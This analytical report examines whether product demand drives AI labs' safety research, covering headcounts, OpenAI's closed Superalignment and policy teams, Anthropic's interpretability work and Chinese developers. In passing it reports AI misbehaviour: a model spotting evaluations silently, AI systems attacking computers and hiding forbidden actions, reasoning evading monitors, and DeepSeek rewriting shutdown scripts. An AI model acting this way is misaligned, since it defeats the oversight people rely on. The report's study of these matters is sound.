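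That is some of the best evidence against the claim that product demand enlarged the teams, but without growth rates for earlier years, it is unclear whether 39% was a jump or the usual pace. Part of the team was also writing Google's safety framework and running the tests it calls for, work that a company expecting regulation would want regardless of what its leaders believed.

### Fifteen people or 200

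McAleese's figure of 15 and Kolter's figure of 200 can both be reasonable for OpenAI's safety staff. McAleese counted teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. Kolter also included specification writers, investigators, and people who build guardrails or test models for catastrophic risks. Only Kolter's figure would include someone who decides how ChatGPT should answer a question about medicines.

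Hiring between the two dates cannot explain much of the gap, because the safety systems team alone had more than 80 people in November 2024, before McAleese made his estimate of 15.

Olson's total for four labs has the same problem. Mentat reports that it was 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees and included about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, compared with McAleese's 70. Olson's figure is about 2.4 times McAleese's for those two labs and 13 times for OpenAI, so most of the disagreement is about which OpenAI staff do safety work. Mentat complains that Olson did not define "safety", although alignment research, stress-testing, moderation and policy are different jobs.

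Reorganisations make counts by team even less reliable. OpenAI later divided its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, but a count of only dedicated safety teams would show a fall. At Google, the long-term safety team did much of the work on severe risks in 2024. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that a huge number of teams across the company now share that work. A headcount of their own team would miss most of this expansion.

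### How McAleese made his estimates

McAleese estimated each organisation's safety staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then making what he called an "intuitive guess". For the labs, he also considered their research agendas. He acknowledged that he could be missing many employees who work on safety only part of the time. One reader was surprised that his figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people.

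Other errors make the count too high instead. McAleese also listed organisations doing non-technical work such as policy, including an institute counted as 25 people. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who worked at the institute objected to the entry on another forum, and thought perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant.

The figures for earlier years are much less reliable than those for 2025, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had as many safety staff as it has now. His graph therefore gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded and six years before the first public record of a safety group there. Those 30 are more than half of his 2015 total of about 50. A reader who had been around at the time remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

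Inflated early figures make growth look slower. McAleese fitted a curve to his totals since 2010 and found that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year, reaching 604 in 2025. From 2015 to 2025, his totals rose from 50 to 604, or about 28% a year. If the 2015 total were 30 instead, the rate would be 35%.

Another reader noticed that McAleese kept raising his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, but three years later he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people he had previously missed, his current total might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumption about how each one grew. His earlier model, which started each organisation with one person and had it grow steadily, was probably more realistic.

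The method is even less suited to testing whether demand enlarged the labs' teams, because it assumes each team stayed the same size from the lab's founding to 2025. All of the growth therefore comes from new organisations. The 21% would be the same whether OpenAI had hired its 15 researchers in 2016 or in 2024. It is useful as a rough figure for the field, but it cannot show whether any lab expanded its team after ChatGPT.

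### A growing team with a shrinking share

A safety team can grow every year and still become a smaller part of its company. Suppose a company goes from 300 employees to 3,000 in four years. Its yearly growth factor is

(3,000 / 300)^(1/4) = 10^0.25 ≈ 1.78

or growth of 78% a year. OpenAI has grown at least that fast. It had about 300 employees in mid-2022, and Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reported in March 2026 that it planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, which implies that it already had more than 4,000.

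If a team starts with a share s₀ of the staff and grows at a yearly rate g while the company grows at a rate G, its share after t years is

s = s₀ × [(1 + g) / (1 + G)]^t

The table starts with 30 safety staff out of 300 and applies three growth rates: McAleese's 21% for the field, the 39% by which Google DeepMind's team grew in 2023, and the company's own 78%.

| Year | Company staff | Safety team growing 21% a year | Growing 39% a year | Growing 78% a year |
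|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) | 30 (10%) |
| 1 | 533 | 36 (6.8%) | 42 (7.8%) | 53 (10%) |
| 2 | 949 | 44 (4.6%) | 58 (6.1%) | 95 (10%) |
| 3 | 1,687 | 53 (3.2%) | 81 (4.8%) | 169 (10%) |
| 4 | 3,000 | 64 (2.1%) | 112 (3.7%) | 300 (10%) |

At 21% annual growth, the team more than doubles over the four years, but its share halves in less than two. Even at DeepMind's faster rate, the share falls by almost two-thirds over the four years.

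The share of staff working on safety also fell at OpenAI. Alignment researchers made up about 10% of its staff in mid-2022. Kolter's 200 were less than 5% in 2026, and his definition of safety was much broader, so the fall on a consistent definition must have been steeper. Holding that share would have been even harder at Anthropic, which grew roughly tenfold in the two years to late 2025 and had about 2,000 people in February 2026, according to Olson. Its safety teams would have had to triple every year to keep up.

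New sales and support staff reduce every research team's share of a lab's workforce, so a falling share does not show that managers thought safety research was worthless to the product. A comparison with other researchers would be fairer. Alignment accounted for about a fifth of OpenAI's research staff in mid-2022, but no comparable later figure exists. One reader of McAleese's analysis thought the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. If both rates are about right, safety's share of researchers also fell, but much more slowly than its share of all staff.

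### Job postings

The labs' job postings give some idea of where the new money has gone. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the jobs that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

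According to the study, 21 of OpenAI's openings, or 3%, were for designing its own chips, which implies about 700 openings in total. Roughly 50 were in research and 200 in sales. Many of the sales jobs were for engineers who help customers put AI to use. These engineering jobs had grown from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI.

Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety as a separate category, so it is unclear from their figures whether safety hiring rose or fell. They also warned that a single posting may lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large already or may not exist yet. Still, customers' money was mostly paying for staff to find and serve more customers. OpenAI had 50 research openings and more than 4,000 employees, which makes a rapid rise in its safety research unlikely unless it was recruiting safety researchers under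 other headings.

### Safety's share of publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure the labs' priorities by what they publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers, which begins in 2023. A Google language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then converted each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company.

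The share of Anthropic's publications that were about safety fell steadily, while the share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic owed its reputation as the safety company mainly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. But he acknowledged that safety researchers might still have made up the same share of Anthropic's staff while the people building products such as Claude Code, its programming assistant, became more vocal.

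LessWrong readers found serious problems with the data in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Finke had left out a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. One reader listed 15 missing posts as examples, a large number relative to the sample of 86. Several are from 2025, so including them would weaken the downward trend and might remove it. Finke agreed that a new version would have to include them.

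A second objection is that the labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so even after that correction, the total against which Finke measured safety research would omit much of their work. DeepMind also publishes a great deal of work in other sciences, which makes its safety share look small next to the other labs'. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capabilities research after about six months, but a reader replied that frontier labs rarely share it at all. If so, only someone with access to the labs' private work could calculate safety's share of their research.

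Even if Finke's trends are accurate, they fit poorly with the explanation that product demand drives safety research. Safety's share of Anthropic's publications fell while its sales grew enormously, although Anthropic may not have published its most commercially useful safety work.

### When hiring rose, and for which jobs

OpenAI's alignment research staff grew sharply around the time of InstructGPT, and its guardrail and testing staff grew sharply after ChatGPT. The first guardrail and testing jobs date back to the API. In 2021 OpenAI was hiring people to set up safety rules and procedures for API customers, and Johannes Heidecke, who later ran safety systems, joined that year as a safety analyst, according to The Next Web. Product-facing safety work therefore began once OpenAI had a product and expanded when ChatGPT became popular, much as the product-demand explanation predicts.

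The same posts also fit the account based on reputation and regulation. That account predicted many jobs in testing and documentation, and ChatGPT's success attracted journalists and lawmakers as well as customers. McAleese's graphs show growth in non-technical work, which covers policy and governance across the whole field, speeding up around 2023. The headcounts do not show whether OpenAI hired a given tester to keep a business customer or to satisfy a regulator.

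Outside the labs, safety research was already booming before ChatGPT brought the technology to public attention at the end of November 2022, and its release made less difference than one might expect. McAleese's list of organisations doing technical safety work includes 23 founded in 2021 and 2022, almost all of which must have begun before the release, and 25 founded in the two years afterwards. He estimates that the earlier group now employs about 230 people and the later one about 220. The earlier group includes Anthropic, but most of the others are small research groups that don't sell chatbots.

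A shortage of researchers may also have limited the growth of the labs' long-term teams. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's team considered people by far its scarcest resource and thought none of its projects lacked computing power. A lab with money for more alignment researchers might not have found enough worth hiring, whereas many more people can write usage policies or build filters. OpenAI's product-facing safety staff could therefore have grown faster than its long-term research staff even if the company valued both equally.

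Anthropic is the hardest case to judge, because the only separate figure for its technical safety staff is McAleese's guess of 40. That would be only 2% of the company's about 2,000 employees, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's total for the four labs. There is also no earlier count, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its safety teams grew because Claude was selling.

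## What happened to safety programmes with no product use

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams whose work did little or nothing for ChatGPT users. If customer revenue sustains safety work, we would expect companies to cut teams like these first when chips or money run short. Anthropic has funded research that is similarly hard to sell since it was founded, and has not ended it.

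### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The team was led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. Their goal was to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. They expected RLHF to stop working for such systems because people could not reliably judge the outputs.

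The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use enormous amounts of computing power to have it do the remaining research. The plan required a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to check the answers, and automatic searches for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

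None of this research would have improved ChatGPT in the near future. OpenAI described the work as additional to its efforts to make current models safe. OpenAI also planned to share the results widely, and considered helping to align other companies' models an important part of the work. A company that expected the research to give it a sales advantage would have had reason to keep the results private.

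### The promise of 20%

OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. One of his sources said it could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

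The total compute promised differs by a factor of four between these readings. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's compute as OpenAI bought more. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that OpenAI starts with 100 units of compute a year and doubles its supply annually. The percentages show the team's share of each year's supply.

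| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200) | Year 3 (400) | Year 4 (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) |
| 5% every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 1.5% for three years, then the rest | 1.5 (1.5%) | 1.5 (0.8%) | 1.5 (0.4%) | 15.5 (1.9%) |

The team would receive 80 of the 1,500 units available over four years (about 5%) on the most generous reading, and 20 units (1.3%) on the other two. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to aligning superintelligent systems, not strictly to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the pledge too.

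Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between revisions, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

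According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share of compute was around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This would be consistent with the third reading, under which most of the compute was to come in the final year. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before that year began.

Kahn's sources were anonymous. They had reason to be afraid, since departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, and the two publications may also have relied on some of the same people. Still, Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI has not published figures that contradict him.

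### What the team published

In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak AI system can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising machines more intelligent than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a much more capable model on those labels. If the capable model only copied the small one, it would repeat the mistakes.

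They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% right when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 80% right after learning only from the weak model's answers, it has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or two-thirds. In the experiments, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019, and typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task with the most obvious use in a product.

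One source told Kahn that a lack of compute prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. The published study was a start on a four-year programme, and no one can say what the team would have achieved with more chips.

### The resignations of May 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the group into its broader research. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue working on alignment.

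Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Testing may well be the better way to make AI safe, but it is the kind of safety work a company needs before it can release a product. This evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected which safety research OpenAI funded more than whether it funded any.

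The losses continued over the summer, and by August OpenAI's long-term safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16 by Daniel Kokotajlo's count, with departures from several teams. He told Goldman that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company became more commercial. He also described a chilling effect on research about the risks of advanced AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

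Two of the people who left had contributed a lot to OpenAI's products. According to Christiano, John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Jeffrey Wu was the second-named author of the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep both, so it seems unlikely that they left because the company had no use for them. By 2026 Wu was working on interpretability at Anthropic.

Some of the work also continued at OpenAI. According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed had moved to teams that let them work on similar projects. That supports the company's position that other teams took over the work, although permission to continue a project is worth much less than a team with its own budget.

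### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied which policies would help the company and the rest of society prepare for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years, partly to work with fewer constraints, as Fortune (2024) reported. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it, and he expected to be freer to publish outside the company.

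OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its members. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report carried by NBC DFW, that the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do his policy research outside industry. The statement did not explain who inside OpenAI would do the research. One of his colleagues, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on whether AI systems might be sentient, left soon afterwards because there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work.

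Some of the team's projects were to move to a group called Mission Alignment, according to *OpenAI Exodus Continues AGI Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*. Altman had announced the group a month earlier, on the day Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that this team had also closed, after less than a year and a half, and that its seven members had moved to other teams. Any project that had moved there from AGI Readiness had therefore lost its team twice in 16 months. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that he described the new job as studying how the world will change in response to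 AI, so a small part of the earlier work may have continued with him.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team existed to remind the company of its mission and, despite its name, was not mainly a technical research group. It had no customers, and OpenAI closed it while the company was growing rapidly. The closure did not end alignment research at OpenAI, which still had a separate team for it. A job advertisement for that team described methods to make AI follow human intentions even in high-stakes or adversarial situations. Business customers would also want AI that does this.

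### Interpretability at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team is the best counterexample. In its 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the team compared its task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The team hoped to explain existing safety problems and perhaps to anticipate those of future models (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). Dario Amodei has said that the work had no commercial value for about four years, roughly 2021 to 2025. Over that period, Anthropic went from having no product to annual sales in the billions.

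The research later became useful for checking new models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity, into ordinary language. One copy of the model turns a list into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

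Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. In some tests the model believed it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. The tool's training does not directly reward true or easily understood descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also released their code and versions of the tool for popular open models. Customers benefit only indirectly from better audits, and competitors can use the code too.

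The interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, it announced that over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Explaining a whole model had proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text was going better.

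Lindsey gave several reasons for the change, all of them about safety:

- Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss signs of trouble. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI had reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of a predecessor.
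- AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and to explain the causes to the public.
- Anthropic wanted to predict how its training would affect the alignment of future models.

Anthropic had publicly filed to sell shares less than six weeks earlier, and investors like research that pays off in 18 months. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but the change had been under way for a year, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change without any share sale in prospect. Smith wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems it considered critical to making artificial general intelligence go well. The two rival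 teams abandoned much the same goal within about a year, probably because it was harder than they had hoped.

Safety and commercial reasons for interpretability research are also becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic now runs monitors based on interpretability tools on models in use, though Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. A business that lets Claude work on its computers would welcome a monitor that detects Claude attacking other people's computers. Amodei had already made a commercial case for the research, arguing that companies avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings partly because nobody can look inside a model and set firm limits on what it will do.

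OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying or working with Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Commercial demand may therefore help to sustain interpretability research in future, but it does not explain why Anthropic funded the early work.

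### Model welfare

Model welfare research is the study of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally and, if they might, how people should treat them. It is meant to protect AI systems rather than people, so it falls outside this report's definition of safety research. It is still a useful test of whether a company funds only work it can sell, since such a company should have no interest in it.

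Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it gave two of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution for the models' own sake. Customer demand probably doesn't explain this feature, since it cuts off paying users, though Anthropic limited it to extreme cases that almost no user would encounter.

The programme's cost is tiny compared with Anthropic's sales, so its survival is weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice. Concern for reputation could also explain some of the spending, because the subject attracts press coverage and a product that might have feelings sounds impressively advanced. Interpretability research is stronger evidence because it took a larger team and a lot of computing power over several years.

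Even interpretability costs little compared with giving up sales. In October 2026 Amodei answered critics with a list of safety measures Anthropic had taken in the past year at considerable commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which included aggressive filters against biological weapons, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Neither interpretability nor model welfare appears in the summary. Amodei was choosing examples to persuade his critics, and evidently other measures had cost Anthropic more.

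### Other reasons why teams close

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted for the firing and told Altman the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never went back to work. Sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only member of Superalignment with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and five of them said the compute shortage got worse after the crisis. If they are right, a safety programme lost its protector in a power struggle, as the conviction explanation would predict.

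Another source disputed this and said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November. But if OpenAI was already refusing requests while Sutskever was chief scientist and on the board, the crisis cannot be the whole explanation. The managers who refused had other uses for the chips, most obviously training new models and serving a rapidly growing number of customers.

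Scarcity explains the treatment of Superalignment better than the other two closures. Policy researchers need few chips, and seven salaries are a trivial cost for a company of OpenAI's size. A simpler explanation for the closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment is that each team's leader left or took a new job. Superalignment also lost both its leaders just before it closed. Any company might break up a team that has lost its leader, whatever the team worked on.

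Personal conflict is harder to assess. Leike and Kokotajlo both left distrusting the company's leaders, and Altman told the New Yorker, as reported by Tech Brew, that he is out of tune with much of traditional AI safety. A chief executive who dislikes a group's outlook may neglect it for reasons unrelated to sales. But Leike's dispute was about resources and priorities, so it had a commercial element even if it was also personal. The refused requests came before his resignation and, by his account, helped cause it.

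The theory that companies protect their best-known programmes to preserve their reputation does not explain the end of Superalignment well. OpenAI had advertised Superalignment as one of its most important projects, and closing it brought some of the worst publicity the company had received on safety.

### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it closes teams that don't work on safety. By 2021 it had disbanded its robotics team, whose work was meant to make AI more capable. Robotics was also a long way from any product, which suggests that any research a company can't sell may be at risk of closure, not only safety research.

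News coverage further distorts the comparison between safety and product teams. Platformer ran an exclusive on the closure of a seven-person team with "alignment" in its name, but a payment software team of the same size would probably close without any coverage. Suppose a lab closes 15 of its 60 product teams and two of its eight long-term safety teams in a year. The closure rate is 25% for both, but the public hears only about the safety teams.

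A fair test would list every team at a lab on a given date, with its size and purpose, and follow them all for several years. It would compare safety teams with product teams and with other research teams of similar size and age. It would also have to follow the projects, because when 25 people are reassigned, their work may continue or stop. For compute, the test would need each team's requests and the share that managers granted. OpenAI's refusals of Superalignment's requests would be weaker evidence if it was refusing nearly everyone.

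Some of this information may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their computing power, and gives initial figures for Anthropic. The company also plans to let outside evaluators check these measurements. If other labs did the same and listed long-term safety research separately from work on current products, a promise like OpenAI's 20% would be easy to check.

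## Chinese developers as a comparison

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had founders or early researchers who feared advanced AI, so their histories cannot show what customer demand alone would have led them to do. Chinese developers provide better evidence. They sell similar chatbots and coding assistants and train them in similar ways, but most of their founders did not set out to prevent a catastrophe. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, began as an online marketplace. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up founded in 2023.

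If product demand fully explained safety research, Chinese developers would do a lot of preference training and content filtering and little other safety research. The comparison only works if their products are similar to American ones, and by 2026 they were. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* put Z.ai's newest model about level with the best American ones on tests of coding agents. But a joint American and British evaluation, reported by Lawfare, found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American models from six months earlier.

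### What the four companies do

All four companies have described preference training in technical reports. Alibaba's first Qwen report, from 2023, described RLHF with a reward model and PPO, as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. Zhipu's *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reported that human feedback gave its chatbot about 15% more wins on Chinese tasks than training on demonstrations alone. DeepSeek added a round of reinforcement learning to its reasoning model R1 that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Moonshot had Kimi K2 compare its own answers against written criteria. These companies adopted the methods without founders who feared AI, but they did not have to invent them because OpenAI had already published them.

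Published safety tests are much rarer. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including these four, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The percentages may exaggerate the neglect, since a company that releases a model in ten sizes might test only the largest, and companies can test without publishing. A count of flagship models would be fairer, but nine launches with published results in almost six years is still very few.

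DeepSeek has recently done more. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for skipping safety tests on its V3.2 model, but accepted that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. For a later model, DeepSeek commissioned tests from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that evaluates AI risks. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI states that DeepSeek had no say over the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance.

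The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advised caution about such results because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Few customers would have asked for this test, so the commission is some evidence against explaining safety research by product demand alone. But the results came out in late November, about three months after the date in the model's name, which suggests they did not affect the decision to release it.

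The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba's cloud division and DeepSeek) but not Moonshot. None of the three had published a framework for severe risks. The reviewers thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership, and one criticism was that deferring entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

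The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher grades for having dedicated safety teams. However, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reported in October that the research unit of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would be the first frontier lab in China with a dedicated safety and alignment department. Both can be true if Z.ai's and Alibaba's teams mainly secure products and filter content, but the companies have published too little for outsiders to be sure.

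| Developer | Preference training | Safety tests outsiders can see | Framework for severe risks | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Assessment by Concordia AI, November 2026 | None published | No credit from reviewers |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Yes | More open than its peers about misaligned behaviour | None published | Qwen team and company security team |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Cyberattack scores for GLM-5.3 | None published | Dedicated team |
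| Moonshot (Kimi) | Yes | American and British government tests of Kimi K3 | Not graded | Not graded |

### State-backed institutes

Many of the Chinese researchers who study severe risks work outside these companies. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing such risks, as well as test results, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national group on AI safety standards. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In February 2025 China also launched an association that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

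Research output has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports 57 for April 2026, almost four times as many, and says the research groups are concentrated at universities.

Crediting the Shanghai laboratory's framework to Chinese industry would make the companies look much more careful than their own records suggest. The framework does show that some people in China take severe risks seriously. Chinese companies could have hired people with these concerns, but so far they have mostly left the subject to institutes and universities. A company might reasonably think that a public body should do this work, but in that case demand from its customers isn't driving the research.

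### China's rules on generative AI

After ChatGPT's release, Chinese officials quickly drafted rules for similar products. The first draft required all training data to comply with the government's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, the requirement would have set Chinese companies back by months, and it never took effect. The rules that came into force in August 2023 still made companies responsible for what their chatbots say.

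China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turned this responsibility into a test in 2024. A company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics or history would fail the last requirement.

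To pass, a company has to train its model to tell acceptable questions from forbidden ones, which is ordinary post-training. Customers benefit too, because the 5% limit discourages needless refusals. Strong preference training and filtering in China could therefore come from the law, from customers or from both. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because the product-demand explanation predicts the same practices.

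The authorities' priorities may also explain the lack of research on whether models might deceive people or resist control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to the state's approach to AI and constrain companies and scientists. AI Safety in China reported that a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that when the authorities began building a safety benchmark in July 2026, the concerns included data leaks and made-up facts. A company that followed these signals would spend little on studying deception or loss of control.

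### Other differences between the countries

Voluntary commitments have had much less effect than the law. Zhipu signed the 2024 Seoul commitments on protocols for severe risks. When AI Frontiers checked, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek did not join a later round of commitments. Signing seems to have changed so little that it can hardly explain the differences between Chinese and American companies.

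Open-weight release matters more. The leading Chinese developers let anyone download and modify many of their models. The developers cannot monitor or ban people who run their own copies, and as Transformer points out, these users can easily remove the guardrails. In Concordia AI's tests, attempts to get round DeepSeek's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but a user who downloads the model can run it without them. Spending on safeguards therefore provides less protection for an open-weight model. But a company cannot recall an open-weight model, so it has more reason to test the model before release. Openness therefore explains weak safeguards better than it explains a lack of testing.

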